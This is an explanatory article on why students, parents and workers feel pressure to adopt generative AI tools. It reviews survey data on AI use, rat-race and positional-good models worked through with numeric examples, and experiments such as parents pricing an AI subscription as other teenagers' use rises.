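# The pressure to learn AI tools: fear of falling behind in education and work

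## Who is under pressure to learn AI tools, and what the pressure consists of

The pressure to learn AI tools is the expectation that students and workers will become skilled users of generative artificial intelligence (AI) or fall behind people who are. Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Employers, teachers and parents voice this expectation. Colleagues and classmates add to the pressure by using the tools, and many people put it on themselves. It remains unclear why people give in to it. Some take up AI because it helps them, while others may do so mainly because they fear what will happen if everyone else uses it and they do not.

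### Using AI and building it

The phrase "AI skills" covers both AI user skills, which are the ability to do good work with AI tools, and AI specialist skills, which are the ability to build, train or engineer AI systems. Specialists may use machine learning, for instance, in which a program learns patterns from data.

An office assistant who answers the mail, keeps the minutes and books rooms for a department of forty people, for example, shows user skills when she uses an AI tool to turn her rough meeting notes into usable minutes. She knows to list who was present and to ask for the decisions separately from the discussion, and she notices when the tool puts the treasurer's budget figure under the wrong project. She also knows which letters to write herself. The department would need specialist skills if it wanted its own system for sorting the mail. Someone would have to collect several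 thousand old messages, label each with the person who should have received it, train a model on them, measure how often it errs and retrain it when the staff changes. An engineer who could do this might well write worse minutes than the assistant, whose job doesn't require these specialist skills.

Programming no longer separates users from specialists, because AI tools now write working programs from a plain description. If the assistant asks an AI tool for a script that renames the scanned invoices and checks the result on ten files, she is still a user. She would need specialist skills only to work on the AI system itself.

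Surveys sometimes rate using AI and building it on a single scale. SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026 and asked those with experience of AI at work to rate themselves. An "intermediate" on its scale handles various AI applications with moderate proficiency, while an "expert" works extensively in AI research, development or implementation. An office assistant who gets excellent work out of Copilot every day could therefore reasonably choose "intermediate". Of those who rated themselves, 69% chose that level or lower, which may partly reflect that most people do not build AI, and not only a shortage of competent users.

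### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported shares of 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier, from a survey of about 23,000 employees. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes these figures more reliable than most in this field, but they still depend on people recognising AI when they use it.

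AI use is lower when counted by firm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported the latest figures from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which 25.0% of US establishments use AI and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the survey's six-round average in October 2026 was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

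Half of employees can use AI when only a quarter of firms do, because most firms are small and the large firms that employ many of the workers are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%. Some people also use AI at work even though their employer has never introduced it, including 8% of the workers in SHRM's survey.

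Measured AI adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded, so figures collected under different wordings can't be read as a single trend. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about "any" business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

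Some figures are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively use AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. "Uses AI" can therefore mean very little use. The choice of statistic also affects the pressure, because an employee without the tools will feel more alone on reading "69% of firms" than on reading "a quarter".

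### Five reasons for adopting AI

A person may start using an AI tool for at least five reasons, and surveys often don't distinguish between them. The most useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to change for the person to stop using the tool.

| Reason | What the person thinks | The person would stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | The tool makes my work better, faster or easier | the tool no longer helped, or something better came along |
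| Social learning | So many others use it that it must be good | a fair trial showed that it is not good, however many use it |
| Fear of falling behind | People who use it will overtake me | the others stopped, or rank no longer mattered |
| Fear of replacement | I may lose my job unless I can use it | the job became safe, or using AI turned out not to protect it |
| Instruction | My employer or teacher told me to | the rule went away, or nobody enforced it |

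The direct benefits of AI are those a worker would get even if nobody else used it. Many workers report such benefits. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing. But *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, so comparing them with non-users can mistake advantages of the job for benefits of AI.

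Social learning and fear of falling behind are easy to confuse because both start when people see others using a tool. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes social learning, in which a buyer infers from other people's purchases that a product is of higher quality, from social utility, in which the value of having the product depends directly on whether someone else has it. Fear of falling behind falls under social utility, as do friendlier motives such as the pleasure of doing something together. *Understanding Peer Effects in Educational Decisions* (Ye, 2018) applies the same distinction to high-school students in Chicago. A classmate who joins an educational programme may reveal something about its worth, or may change what the programme offers to everyone else in it.

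Suppose a student hears that her whole class has signed up for an AI tutor, and then that the company has cancelled all her classmates' accounts. If she wanted the tutor because she trusted their judgement, she still has that reason. But if she was afraid of falling behind them, that fear is gone, although she might now be tempted by the chance to get ahead.

Workers who fear replacement worry about keeping a job at all, while those who fear falling behind worry about their standing relative to others. The two fears overlap when a worker expects to lose the job to a colleague who uses AI. If the worker instead expects the software to do the job alone, skill with it helps only if the employer still needs somebody to run it. Gallup reports that workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely as others to fear displacement. This correlation could arise because fear leads people to use the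 tools, because users become afraid when they see up close what AI can do, or because some occupations offer both more uses for AI and more cause for worry.

Finally, instruction puts pressure on people regardless of what they think of the tool. An employee under an AI mandate (an employer's rule that staff must use AI) can think the software is useless and still open it every morning.

### A student and an analyst

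A student and an analyst both say they have to use AI tools. The student studies economics at a university that lets students choose whether to use AI. Her lecturers grade on a curve, so only a fixed share of the class can get the top mark. She suspects she learns less when an AI tool outlines her essays, but she uses one because half her seminar does. The analyst works for an insurer, where his manager counts how often each person logs in to the firm's AI assistant and brings up the number at the annual review. Correcting the assistant's summaries takes him as long as writing them himself would.

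If the whole seminar gave up AI, the student would gladly go back to writing her own outlines. Research showing that the tool harms learning would not change her behavior much, because she already believes it does. The analyst does not care what his colleagues do, and would stop using AI as soon as his manager stopped counting his use of it. A better tool could turn the analyst's chore into a real help, but it would put the student at an even greater disadvantage if she abstained, because her rivals would have it too.

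Now suppose the analyst also hears that his department will lose two posts, and concludes that he needs to appear comfortable with AI. Either reason is enough to keep him logging in, so he would continue if only the count were dropped or only the posts turned out to be safe. An observer who removed one reason at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Most real users probably have mixed motives like his, and their motives can change. For example, someone may start using a tool because of a rule and continue because it turns out to be useful.

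### What a survey cannot separate and an experiment can

Young workers report the most pressure. In SHRM's survey, 45% of entry-level and early-career staff said they felt pressure to use AI in their roles. When SHRM asked workers where the pressure came from, 38% named leadership, 36% their direct managers and 37% themselves. The student, if she were in a first job, and the analyst would both say they felt pressure, and asking about the source helps only a little in telling the kinds of pressure apart. Pressure from leadership might be an order or a speech about nimble competitors that left the listener afraid for his job. Pressure that workers put on themselves could be any kind in the table except instruction.

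Human Resources Director's *Nearly half of workers say their AI skills aren't keeping pace* (2026) describes a poll by the résumé company Resume Now that comes closer to identifying the motives. Of 1,000 respondents, 39% feared that coworkers who took up AI faster would gain an advantage over them, 35% worried that weak AI skills could endanger their job security, and more than a third felt pushed to learn in their own time. These groups can overlap, and the figures don't show whether anyone acted on their worries. The poll is also weak evidence because Resume Now has an interest in job seekers being anxious. SHRM, whose sample is much larger, has a similar conflict of interest because it sells an AI credential.

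A pollster could ask people whether they would stop using AI tools if their colleagues stopped, but the answers would depend on people knowing their own motives, and there is good evidence that they underrate the influence of others. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents ranked other people's behaviour as their least important reason to save, yet their beliefs about it predicted their own conservation better than the other beliefs in the survey did. In a field experiment, households were then given different reasons to save. Information about what others did changed behaviour most, but the people who received it rated it the least motivating. The study shows that people can rate a motive as least important even when it affects their behaviour most. It does not show that they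 hide a fear of losing rank, because saving electricity is not a contest. Students may also overstate the pressure to use AI, since "I have to" is a more respectable answer than "it is less work".

Experiments can test people's motives without relying on what they say, by changing one circumstance, keeping the rest the same and observing what people do. A 2014 study by Bursztyn and colleagues did this with a brokerage in Brazil. Brokers offered a new investment to pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum investment was about half a typical client's monthly income. When the first client in a pair chose to buy, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. This let the researchers separate wanting the investment from owning it, which usually go together.

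Among second clients who heard nothing about their friend's choice, 42% bought. Among those who heard that the friend had wanted the asset but lost the lottery, 71% bought. This group could learn from the friend's judgement, but the friend did not own the asset, so there was no holding to keep up with. When the friend had wanted the asset and got it, 93% bought. Learning therefore added 29 percentage points, and the friend's possession a further 22. A survey of the same clients could have shown little more than that friends buy alike. Some of the 22 points may reflect clients looking forward to following the investment with a friend, rather than wanting to keep up.

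Similar designs can isolate the other reasons for using AI. An employer could drop a usage rule in randomly chosen offices, or guarantee jobs in some teams, and see whether AI use falls there. The results of such trials apply only to the people and the tool studied, so counting users across a country requires a survey.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) measured the most that parents of teenagers would pay for an AI subscription for their child. Parents named a price, with a chance that their choice would be carried out for real. The average price rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers also put an open question to parents who would have preferred no student to use AI but let their own child use it. About 20% mentioned that non-users fall behind, which was the most frequent kind of answer,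 and the researchers regard that figure as a lower bound. The written answers are consistent with the prices, but only the prices measure how much demand changes with other teenagers' use.

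## When adopting AI becomes a race for relative position

Fear of falling behind makes sense only where a person's result is judged against other people's. A top mark on a curve, for example, is valuable largely because most of the class cannot get it. Economists call this a positional good, meaning that its value to the owner depends on how many others have it. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), and Robert Frank wrote about the contest for status in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). Skill with AI tools may be partly positional. It lets an office assistant write up meeting minutes faster whatever her colleagues do, but it helps her win a promotion only if they are less skilled.

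### Helmets, rat races and clubs

When people compete for position, each may gain by doing more of something, even though everyone would be better off if they all did less. This is a rat race, a term Akerlof (1976) applied to working conditions in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with an ice hockey example. After a stick injured a Boston player's brain in 1969, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Vanity and fear of ridicule played a part, but many players also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, a player could gain a small advantage by risking a head injury, but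 when nobody wore a helmet, they all took that risk without gaining an advantage over each other.

Avinash Dixit's "Clubs with Entrapment" (2003) deals with groups that people join because staying outside gets worse as the membership grows. More recent work described by UNSW (2026) applies a similar idea to social media. "Resistors" who dislike a platform sign up once staying away hurts their social lives too much, much as people go to a party they would rather skip because everyone else is going.

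### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a race could arise with AI. Suppose all the students in a large class would get the same score without AI, and using it adds 10 points. Each student cares about how her score compares with the class average. Being x points above it adds x to her well-being, while being x points below it subtracts 2x. Using AI also subtracts c, which represents the skill she fails to build and will miss later.

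If a share p of the class uses AI, the average rises by 10p. A user is then 10 − 10p ahead of the average, which is worth 10 − 10p to her. A non-user is 10p behind, which is a loss of 20p to her. A student who starts using AI therefore gains (10 − 10p) + 20p, or 10 + 10p, before she subtracts c.

| Share of class using AI | Standing of a non-user | Standing of a user | Gain from adopting | Net gain if c = 8 | Net gain if c = 15 |
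|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| 25% | −5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| 75% | −15 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | −20 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 5 |

With c = 8, each student does better by adopting AI, whatever the others do, so everyone adopts it. Nobody ends up ahead, and each student is at −8 instead of the 0 they would have had without AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

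Schelling asked how many people would have to hold back together before they benefited from doing so. In this class, more than 60% would have to. If 70% gave up AI, they would end at −6, which is better than −8. But the 30% who carried on would end at −1, so everyone who gave it up would be tempted to start again, and this kind of agreement therefore needs someone to enforce it.

With c = 15, the class instead has two stable outcomes. When nobody uses AI, a student who adopts it loses 5, so nobody starts and everyone ends at 0. When everybody uses it, a student who stops loses 5, so nobody stops and everyone ends at −15. The tipping point is at half the class. If 40% of a class of users gave up AI together, they would be better off, at −12, but the rest would still do slightly better by continuing to use it. If 60% gave it up, the others would want to follow, and nobody would have to enforce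 the change afterwards. Schelling noted that in situations like this people may only need to be confident that enough others will switch.

The economics student described earlier would gladly write her own outlines if her whole seminar gave up AI, so she resembles a student with c = 15. A student with c = 8 would keep using AI even if the others gave it up, because she would then get ahead. A person can therefore be caught in a rat race and still truthfully say that she would not stop if the others did.

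Students usually can't see how many of their classmates use AI, so they act on their guesses. With c = 15, a class in which everyone wrongly thinks most of the others use AI will adopt it, making the belief true. Schelling made a similar point about people who would rather go unarmed if others did, but can't tell whether others are carrying concealed weapons. A figure that overstates AI use could therefore raise actual use, even if students learned nothing about the tool from it.

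Classes have both strong and weak students, and this can start a chain of adoption. If c stays at 15 but students' scores differ before anyone uses AI, a student who starts more than 5 points below the average gains from AI even if nobody else uses it, because it gets her out of the range where each point counts double. A student who starts 2 points below the average adopts it once 30% of the class uses it, one at the average once 50% does, and one 2 points above once 70% does. A student more than 5 points above the average never adopts it. How far adoption spreads depends on whether each group is large enough to bring in the next.

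### Why demand rises with other people's use

The gain from adopting rises with p only because students dislike falling behind more than they like getting ahead. If each point counted the same in either direction, a user's standing would still be 10 − 10p, but a non-user's would be −10p. Each additional user would lower both by the same amount, so the gain from switching would stay at 10. If the students cared more about leading, and each point ahead counted double, the gain would be 20 − 10p and would fall as others adopted.

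A purely linear concern for rank can still cause a rat race. With c = 8, students who count each point once all adopt and end at −8, as do those who dread falling behind. Finding that demand did not change with other people's use would therefore not rule out a race, but it would count against the idea that each new user puts more pressure on the remaining non-users.

Demand for AI can also rise when people don't especially dread being behind. The formal model that Bursztyn and colleagues present with their experiment on parents assumes only that other children's use of AI harms non-users more than users. For example, a teacher might set longer assignments once most of the class has AI, leaving non-users short of time while users finish as easily as before. So when parents offer more for an AI subscription as more teenagers use AI, their choices are consistent with the fear in the worked example,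 but they don't show how much worse a point behind feels than a point ahead.

Bursztyn and colleagues define a parent as being in an AI rat race if the parent is willing to pay for the tool but would prefer that it did not exist. This requires the short-run gain to be at least the tool's price plus the later loss of skill. The gain must also be no larger than the total of those two amounts, the harm of being a non-user among users, and the benefit of living among people who have kept their skills. In the class where the tool is free and the later loss of skill is c = 8, everyone uses AI, the harm to a non-user is 20, and there is no wider benefit. The gain of 20 therefore falls between the lower limit of 8 and the upper limit of 28.

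The seller of such a product can raise demand without improving the product. If advertising persuaded the students that each point behind should count three times instead of twice, the gain from adopting would become 10 + 20p, and with c = 15 the tipping point would drop from one half to one quarter. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have an incentive to make it worse not to use their products. Its examples include TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which stops them from seeing full threads.

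### How researchers measured a trap in social media

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use products that they wish did not exist. More than 1,000 US college students took part in the experiments about TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked them to put a price on four weeks without a platform under different conditions. As in the experiment with parents, the answers had real stakes, because the researchers would later draw an offer at random and a student would receive it only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept.

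The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs. They then answered the same question assuming that all other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves.

| Valuation by current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
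|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit when the others have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would thus refuse $50 to quit while others stayed, yet would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes its users better off. In the worked example, a student in the class with c = 8 has the same apparently contradictory preferences. When everyone uses AI, she would give up as many as 12 points to keep it, although she is 8 points worse off than if it did not exist. If she were the only non-user, she would be 20 points worse off instead of 8.

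People without an account objected even more strongly. According to the brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, 83% of those who did not use TikTok and 56% of those who did not use Instagram would pay something for a general deactivation. They would have little reason to pay if other people's use did not affect them. When users who wanted a platform gone were asked why they stayed on it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, named by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

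Some students may have disliked technology companies, or disliked seeing their friends on the phone. The researchers checked for this by repeating the experiment with map apps, which should do little harm to people who don't use them. Users placed a positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5% of respondents said they would rather live in a world without them. Large technology companies also make the leading map apps, so general hostility to such companies is unlikely to explain the results. Dislike of TikTok in particular could still explain part of them.

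The amounts are less certain. In the working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) explain that they would carry out the general deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey thought this about 45% likely. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, which suggests that doubt led the survey to understate the trap. The sample could bias the figures in either direction, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey joined the deactivation study.

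The experiment shows that large numbers of people can be caught in such a trap, but the social media trap is not a contest for rank. Someone who leaves Instagram misses news and invitations but does not necessarily lose rank. Users also benefit from each other's presence, which is why the students wanted less money to leave once others had been asked to leave too. An AI tool, by contrast, outlines an essay just as well when the rest of the class has stopped using it.

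Buying luxury brands is closer to a contest for rank. In a separate survey that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of the paper, 44% of people who had bought themselves brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of these brands, as did 69% of people who owned none. These answers are weaker evidence than the prices for TikTok and Instagram, because no money depended on them.

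### When the race is wasteful

In the worked example so far, AI's only effect on the class is to change who is ahead. If AI also makes people more productive, a race to learn it creates value too. Bursztyn and colleagues note in a footnote that AI's eventual effects on productivity are highly uncertain, and they study the race given what parents believe about those effects.

The model can account for this objection by including a benefit b that a user gets regardless of rank, such as an hour saved or a topic better understood. When everyone uses AI, the differences in rank cancel out and each student ends at b − c. The race is therefore wasteful if the drawbacks of using AI, c, are greater than b. With c = 8 and b = 3, each student ends at −5. With b = 10, each ends at 2, so using AI was worthwhile anyway and the fear of falling behind only made students start sooner.

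Schelling's related condition for the prisoner's dilemma is that a person's choice must affect others more than it affects that person. The two conditions agree when points gained and points lost count equally. A student who adopts AI then gains 10 + b − c, while her classmates lose 10 in total because her 10 extra points raise the average they are all measured against. Their loss is greater than her gain exactly when c is greater than b.

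Competitive pressure can do good if some of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose b = 5 and c = 8, and each person's use of AI also produces benefits worth 6 to customers or colleagues. Without this pressure, nobody would adopt AI, since 5 is less than 8. If everyone adopts it, the total benefit from each person's use is 11, which exceeds the cost by 3. The fear of falling behind then leads to a result that is better overall, although each adopter loses 3 unless customers or colleagues pay them for the benefit.

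Schoolwork is more likely than paid work to meet the condition for waste. An undergraduate essay on inflation is useful mainly because the student learns by writing it and the teacher can use it to judge the student's ability. If AI writes the outline, the student may learn less and the essay may become a worse measure of ability, while a class graded on a curve gets no more top marks than before. An employer usually wants the report or the repaired program itself, and benefits if it arrives sooner. Employees can also lose skills by relying on AI, but that loss matters less if the tool will always be available.

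Education and paid work differ here only in degree, because paid work also has contests with a fixed number of prizes. If five firms bid for one contract and all use AI to write longer proposals, the client still awards one contract and has more to read. Two analysts who learn AI to win the same promotion may waste much of the effort, unless what they learn also improves their work.

In education, the cost c depends partly on how the tool is designed. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in which those who had practised with unrestricted AI scored 17% lower in mathematics once they lost access to it. A version that guided students through problems without giving them the solutions helped while they used it and did little or no harm afterwards. If a whole class adopted such a tutor, nobody would gain in rank, but the students would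 lose little or nothing.

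## Whether students and parents adopt AI for fear of falling behind

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In its experiments, run in 2025 with parents of teenagers, the price that parents offered to pay for an AI subscription rose with other teenagers' use of AI. Whether fear explains the rise depends on how the researchers obtained these prices and what else could have affected them. The evidence on students comes from surveys and interviews, which reveal less about motives.

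### How parents put a price on AI

The study consists of four experiments with parents of children aged 13 to 18. The researchers recruited the parents through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

| Experiment | Parents | What differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, spring 2025 | 993 in the US | Share of other teenagers using AI (20% to 80%); with or without a warning about risks. All parents read about benefits | Price, beliefs, support for a ban |
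| Repeat, spring 2025 | 999 in the US, UK and Canada | The same, but no parent read about benefits | The same |
| June 2025 | 200 in the US, UK and Canada | An imagined share of 20% or 80% | Support for a ban |
| October 2025 | 674 in the US | A reported share of 40% or 80% | Support for a ban, perceived quality of the tool, importance of skills |

In the main experiment, parents named the most money they would give up to get their child three months of Claude Pro, a premium AI plan, which cost $60. For one in every hundred participants, a random sum of money was then drawn. Parents who had named more than that sum got the subscription, and the others got the money.

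Under these rules, parents do best to state what the subscription is really worth to them. For example, a mother might value it at $25. If she says $40 and the draw is $31, she gets the subscription when she would have preferred the $31. If she says $10 and the draw is $18, she gets $18 when she would have preferred the subscription. She can avoid both mistakes only by naming $25.

Each parent named four prices, one for each scenario in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers explained that only the price for the scenario closest to the true share would count. On average, the price rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use. The average across the scenarios was about $23, which implies a rise from about $17 at 20% use to about $28 at 80%.

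Parents would therefore pay about three-fifths of the top price even if only one teenager in five used AI. The other $11 or so depends on how many more teenagers use it. Prices also varied far more between parents than between scenarios, and the share of teenagers using AI explains only about 5% of the variation.

### What a warning about harm changed

All parents in the main experiment read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read a warning about the lower mathematics scores in the Turkish school trial.

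The researchers asked parents to guess how AI had affected students' critical thinking in another study, with a $1 bonus for a close answer. The warning lowered their guesses by 15.8 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations. On average, parents who had read it expected AI to do harm, while the others expected it to help.

Parents who had read the warning offered only 36 cents less on average than the other parents (95% confidence interval, $2.55 less to $1.83 more). But 57% of those who had read it said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

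Wanting a ban while still paying for the tool is typical of a rat race. It is harder to explain why the price parents would pay did not change after the warning. In the worked example of the previous section, a student who expects to lose more skill has a larger c, which lowers her gain from adopting AI by the same amount. Parents in a rat race should likewise keep paying after the warning, but pay less. The formal model by Bursztyn and colleagues allows for an unchanged price because a second effect can cancel this drop. If everyone's skills decline, a child's own skills may be worth less, so losing them matters less. Parents may also give little weight to harm that is years away.

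The results were different in the repeat experiment, where no parent had read about the benefits. The warning lowered the average price by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It also made parents less sensitive to other teenagers' use. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that use, the price rose by $2.09 without the warning and $1.41 with it. The warning therefore lowered the price by about $2 when 20% of teenagers used AI and by about $6 when 80% did. This larger effect when most other teenagers used AI suggests that fear of falling behind did not override parents' concern about harm.

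Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of AI's short-run benefits. The parents could also have been weighing the benefits against the risks. Comparing the two experiments can't show which explanation is right, partly because the repeat included parents from two more countries. But the claim that information about risks leaves demand unchanged holds only for parents who have also read about benefits.

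In the main experiment, 458 of the 993 parents both preferred a ban and let their child use AI at least occasionally. Of these 458 parents, 20% wrote that non-users fall behind, which is about 9% of all parents in the experiment. Some of the others gave answers consistent with preferring a ban. About 13% let their child use AI only outside schoolwork, another 13% allowed only limited use, and 11% said they could not control their child's use.

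Even the 20% could overstate fear. The category included, for example, the answer that teenagers should know how to use AI because it is now so common. A parent might write this out of fear, or because it is useful to know how to use a common tool.

### Whether parents were learning from others

Learning from other families could also raise the price, even if no one feared falling behind. The June and October experiments included checks for signs of such learning.

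In June, each parent imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI and then said whether they would prefer a ban. If wide use had convinced parents that AI was good, fewer should have wanted a ban in the 80% scenario. Support for a ban was 2 percentage points higher in that scenario, but with only 200 parents, the confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 16 points higher. Social learning could therefore have reduced support by as much as 11 points, nearly the size of the 13-point increase from the warning in the main experiment.

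Support for a ban is also an indirect measure of what parents have learned. If a mother concludes from other families' use that AI raises grades a lot, she has a stronger reason to buy it. But she might want a ban just as much as before, because her child would be no further ahead if everyone's grades rose.

In the October experiment, parents read that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI, and then rated the quality of Claude Pro from 1 to 10. Those who had read the higher figure rated it 0.18 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. They did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important for their child's future, and they thought critical thinking mattered more.

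This is better evidence against social learning, but the test was weak. The two figures were 40 points apart, but parents' own estimates of how many teenagers used AI ended up only 15 points apart. At $1.83 per 10 points, that difference would raise the price by less than $3. Even if social learning caused the whole increase, the change in perceived quality behind it might be too small to detect in 674 answers. The October experiment did not ask for prices, so it cannot show how much of the price increase remains when beliefs about quality are held fixed.

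Most of the June parents said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no other child in the class did. Most also thought that a child without AI tools would be at a disadvantage. The first answer bears most directly on fear of falling behind, and both fit a rat race well. But the parents had all just read the warning, and their answers had no consequences.

### How far the prices can be trusted

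Every parent in the main experiment saw all four scenarios on one screen and entered a price beside each. This layout may have led parents to think the prices should differ. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that parents who wanted to please the researchers should also have changed their answers about a ban, but did not. However, each parent in the June experiment saw only one scenario, so they had no contrast to respond to. Showing each parent one scenario and asking for one price would be a more convincing check.

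The stakes were real but small, because each parent had only a one in a hundred chance of being drawn and could expect to lose no more than a few cents by misjudging the price by $10. More than 70% of teenagers already used AI in every region the researchers observed except South Dakota, so the price for the 80% scenario decided nearly all the payouts. Parents did not know this when they answered, and they thought each scenario reasonably likely.

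Only 49.9% of participants passed a comprehension question about the pricing rules, and the researchers excluded the rest. This makes the remaining prices more meaningful, but the parents who passed may be more careful or better educated than those who failed. People who sign up for online research may also be more comfortable with technology than other parents.

The price parents offered reflects demand for an upgrade rather than for AI in general, because 94.5% of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI tools, mostly free ones. A parent who offered nothing might have a child who used the free version every day. The experiment therefore shows that other teenagers' use makes parents want better AI for their child, but not that it led the child to start using AI.

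Parents and students can have different reasons for adopting AI. Parents think about grades and university places, while students also have to find time for homework. Some students would want to use AI to get an assignment over with, regardless of how many classmates used it.

### What students give as their reasons

Students tend to mention time and help with learning before they mention their peers. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 634 students in their analysis, 82.7% used AI during the semester. In an optional question, students could describe what had led them to try AI, what motivated them and what made them hesitate.

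Nearly 25% of the coded answers mentioned saving time, and about 12% described AI as a tutor for when no other help was available. Some students mentioned their peers, but Contractor and Reyes don't report what percentage did. One student noticed that classmates who used AI got better grades and said they learned better with it, "so I gave it a try". That student may have feared falling behind, but may equally have learned from classmates that the tool was good.

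These percentages are rough, partly because only 48.4% of respondents answered the question. The researchers also sorted the answers by keywords, so one answer could count towards several reasons. People tend to underrate how much others influence them, as the Californian study of energy saving showed, so peers may matter more than the answers suggest.

Other answers in the same survey give another reason to doubt that competition for grades is the main motive. While 68.5% of students said AI improved their understanding of course material, only 37.4% said it improved their grades, and 59.3% thought it had no effect on their grades. Students who believe AI does nothing for grades have little reason to fear that classmates will get higher ones by using it, though they might still worry that classmates will finish sooner or be better prepared for a job.

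Among students with first-year grades below the median, 68.5% used AI at least occasionally, compared with 54.1% of the others. The worked example in the previous section predicts this, because students who start below the average gain most from catching up. But weaker students also need more material explained, so the pattern would appear even if nobody cared about rank.

Saving time also matters to students outside Middlebury. According to the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 66% of students who used AI for writing did so because it saved time, as did 77% of those who used it for summaries. These shares are much higher than Middlebury's 25%, but they cover only students who used AI for that task, and the Middlebury students had to write in a reason of their own.

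Large surveys of use and beliefs provide less evidence about motives. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, found in 2026 that 95% of 1,054 UK undergraduates used AI for assessed work and 68% considered AI skills essential. But a skill can be essential even if its value doesn't depend on being better at it than others. For example, a student may need to read English for nearly every job, and this ability is no less useful to her when her classmates have it too.

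The American research organisation RAND found that 62% of students used AI for homework and 67% said it harmed critical thinking. Students may use a tool they believe is harmful for a simpler reason than the pressure to keep up with classmates. A student with an essay due in the morning may take a shortcut she knows is bad for her, even if no one else in the class does.

### Students who say they have no choice

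Many more students report pressure from peers when a survey asks about it directly. Dartmouth (2026) found that 39% of 1,003 US college students felt they had to use AI because their peers did. The share was 40% among 1,201 of Dartmouth's own undergraduates, but only 14% among 332 students about to start there.

The jump from 14% to 40% might mean that university life creates the pressure, but the new students answered before they arrived, and the researchers had adapted their questions to high school, where rules and assignments differ. The survey will run every year, so later rounds may show whether students' answers change as they move through university.

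Students can also feel pressure to use AI without that being the reason they use it. In the national sample, 61% of students used AI to explain difficult concepts, and 52% said that working back and forth with it produced better results than either they or AI would achieve alone. Many of those who felt pressure probably had other reasons for using AI too, and would keep using it if their classmates stopped.

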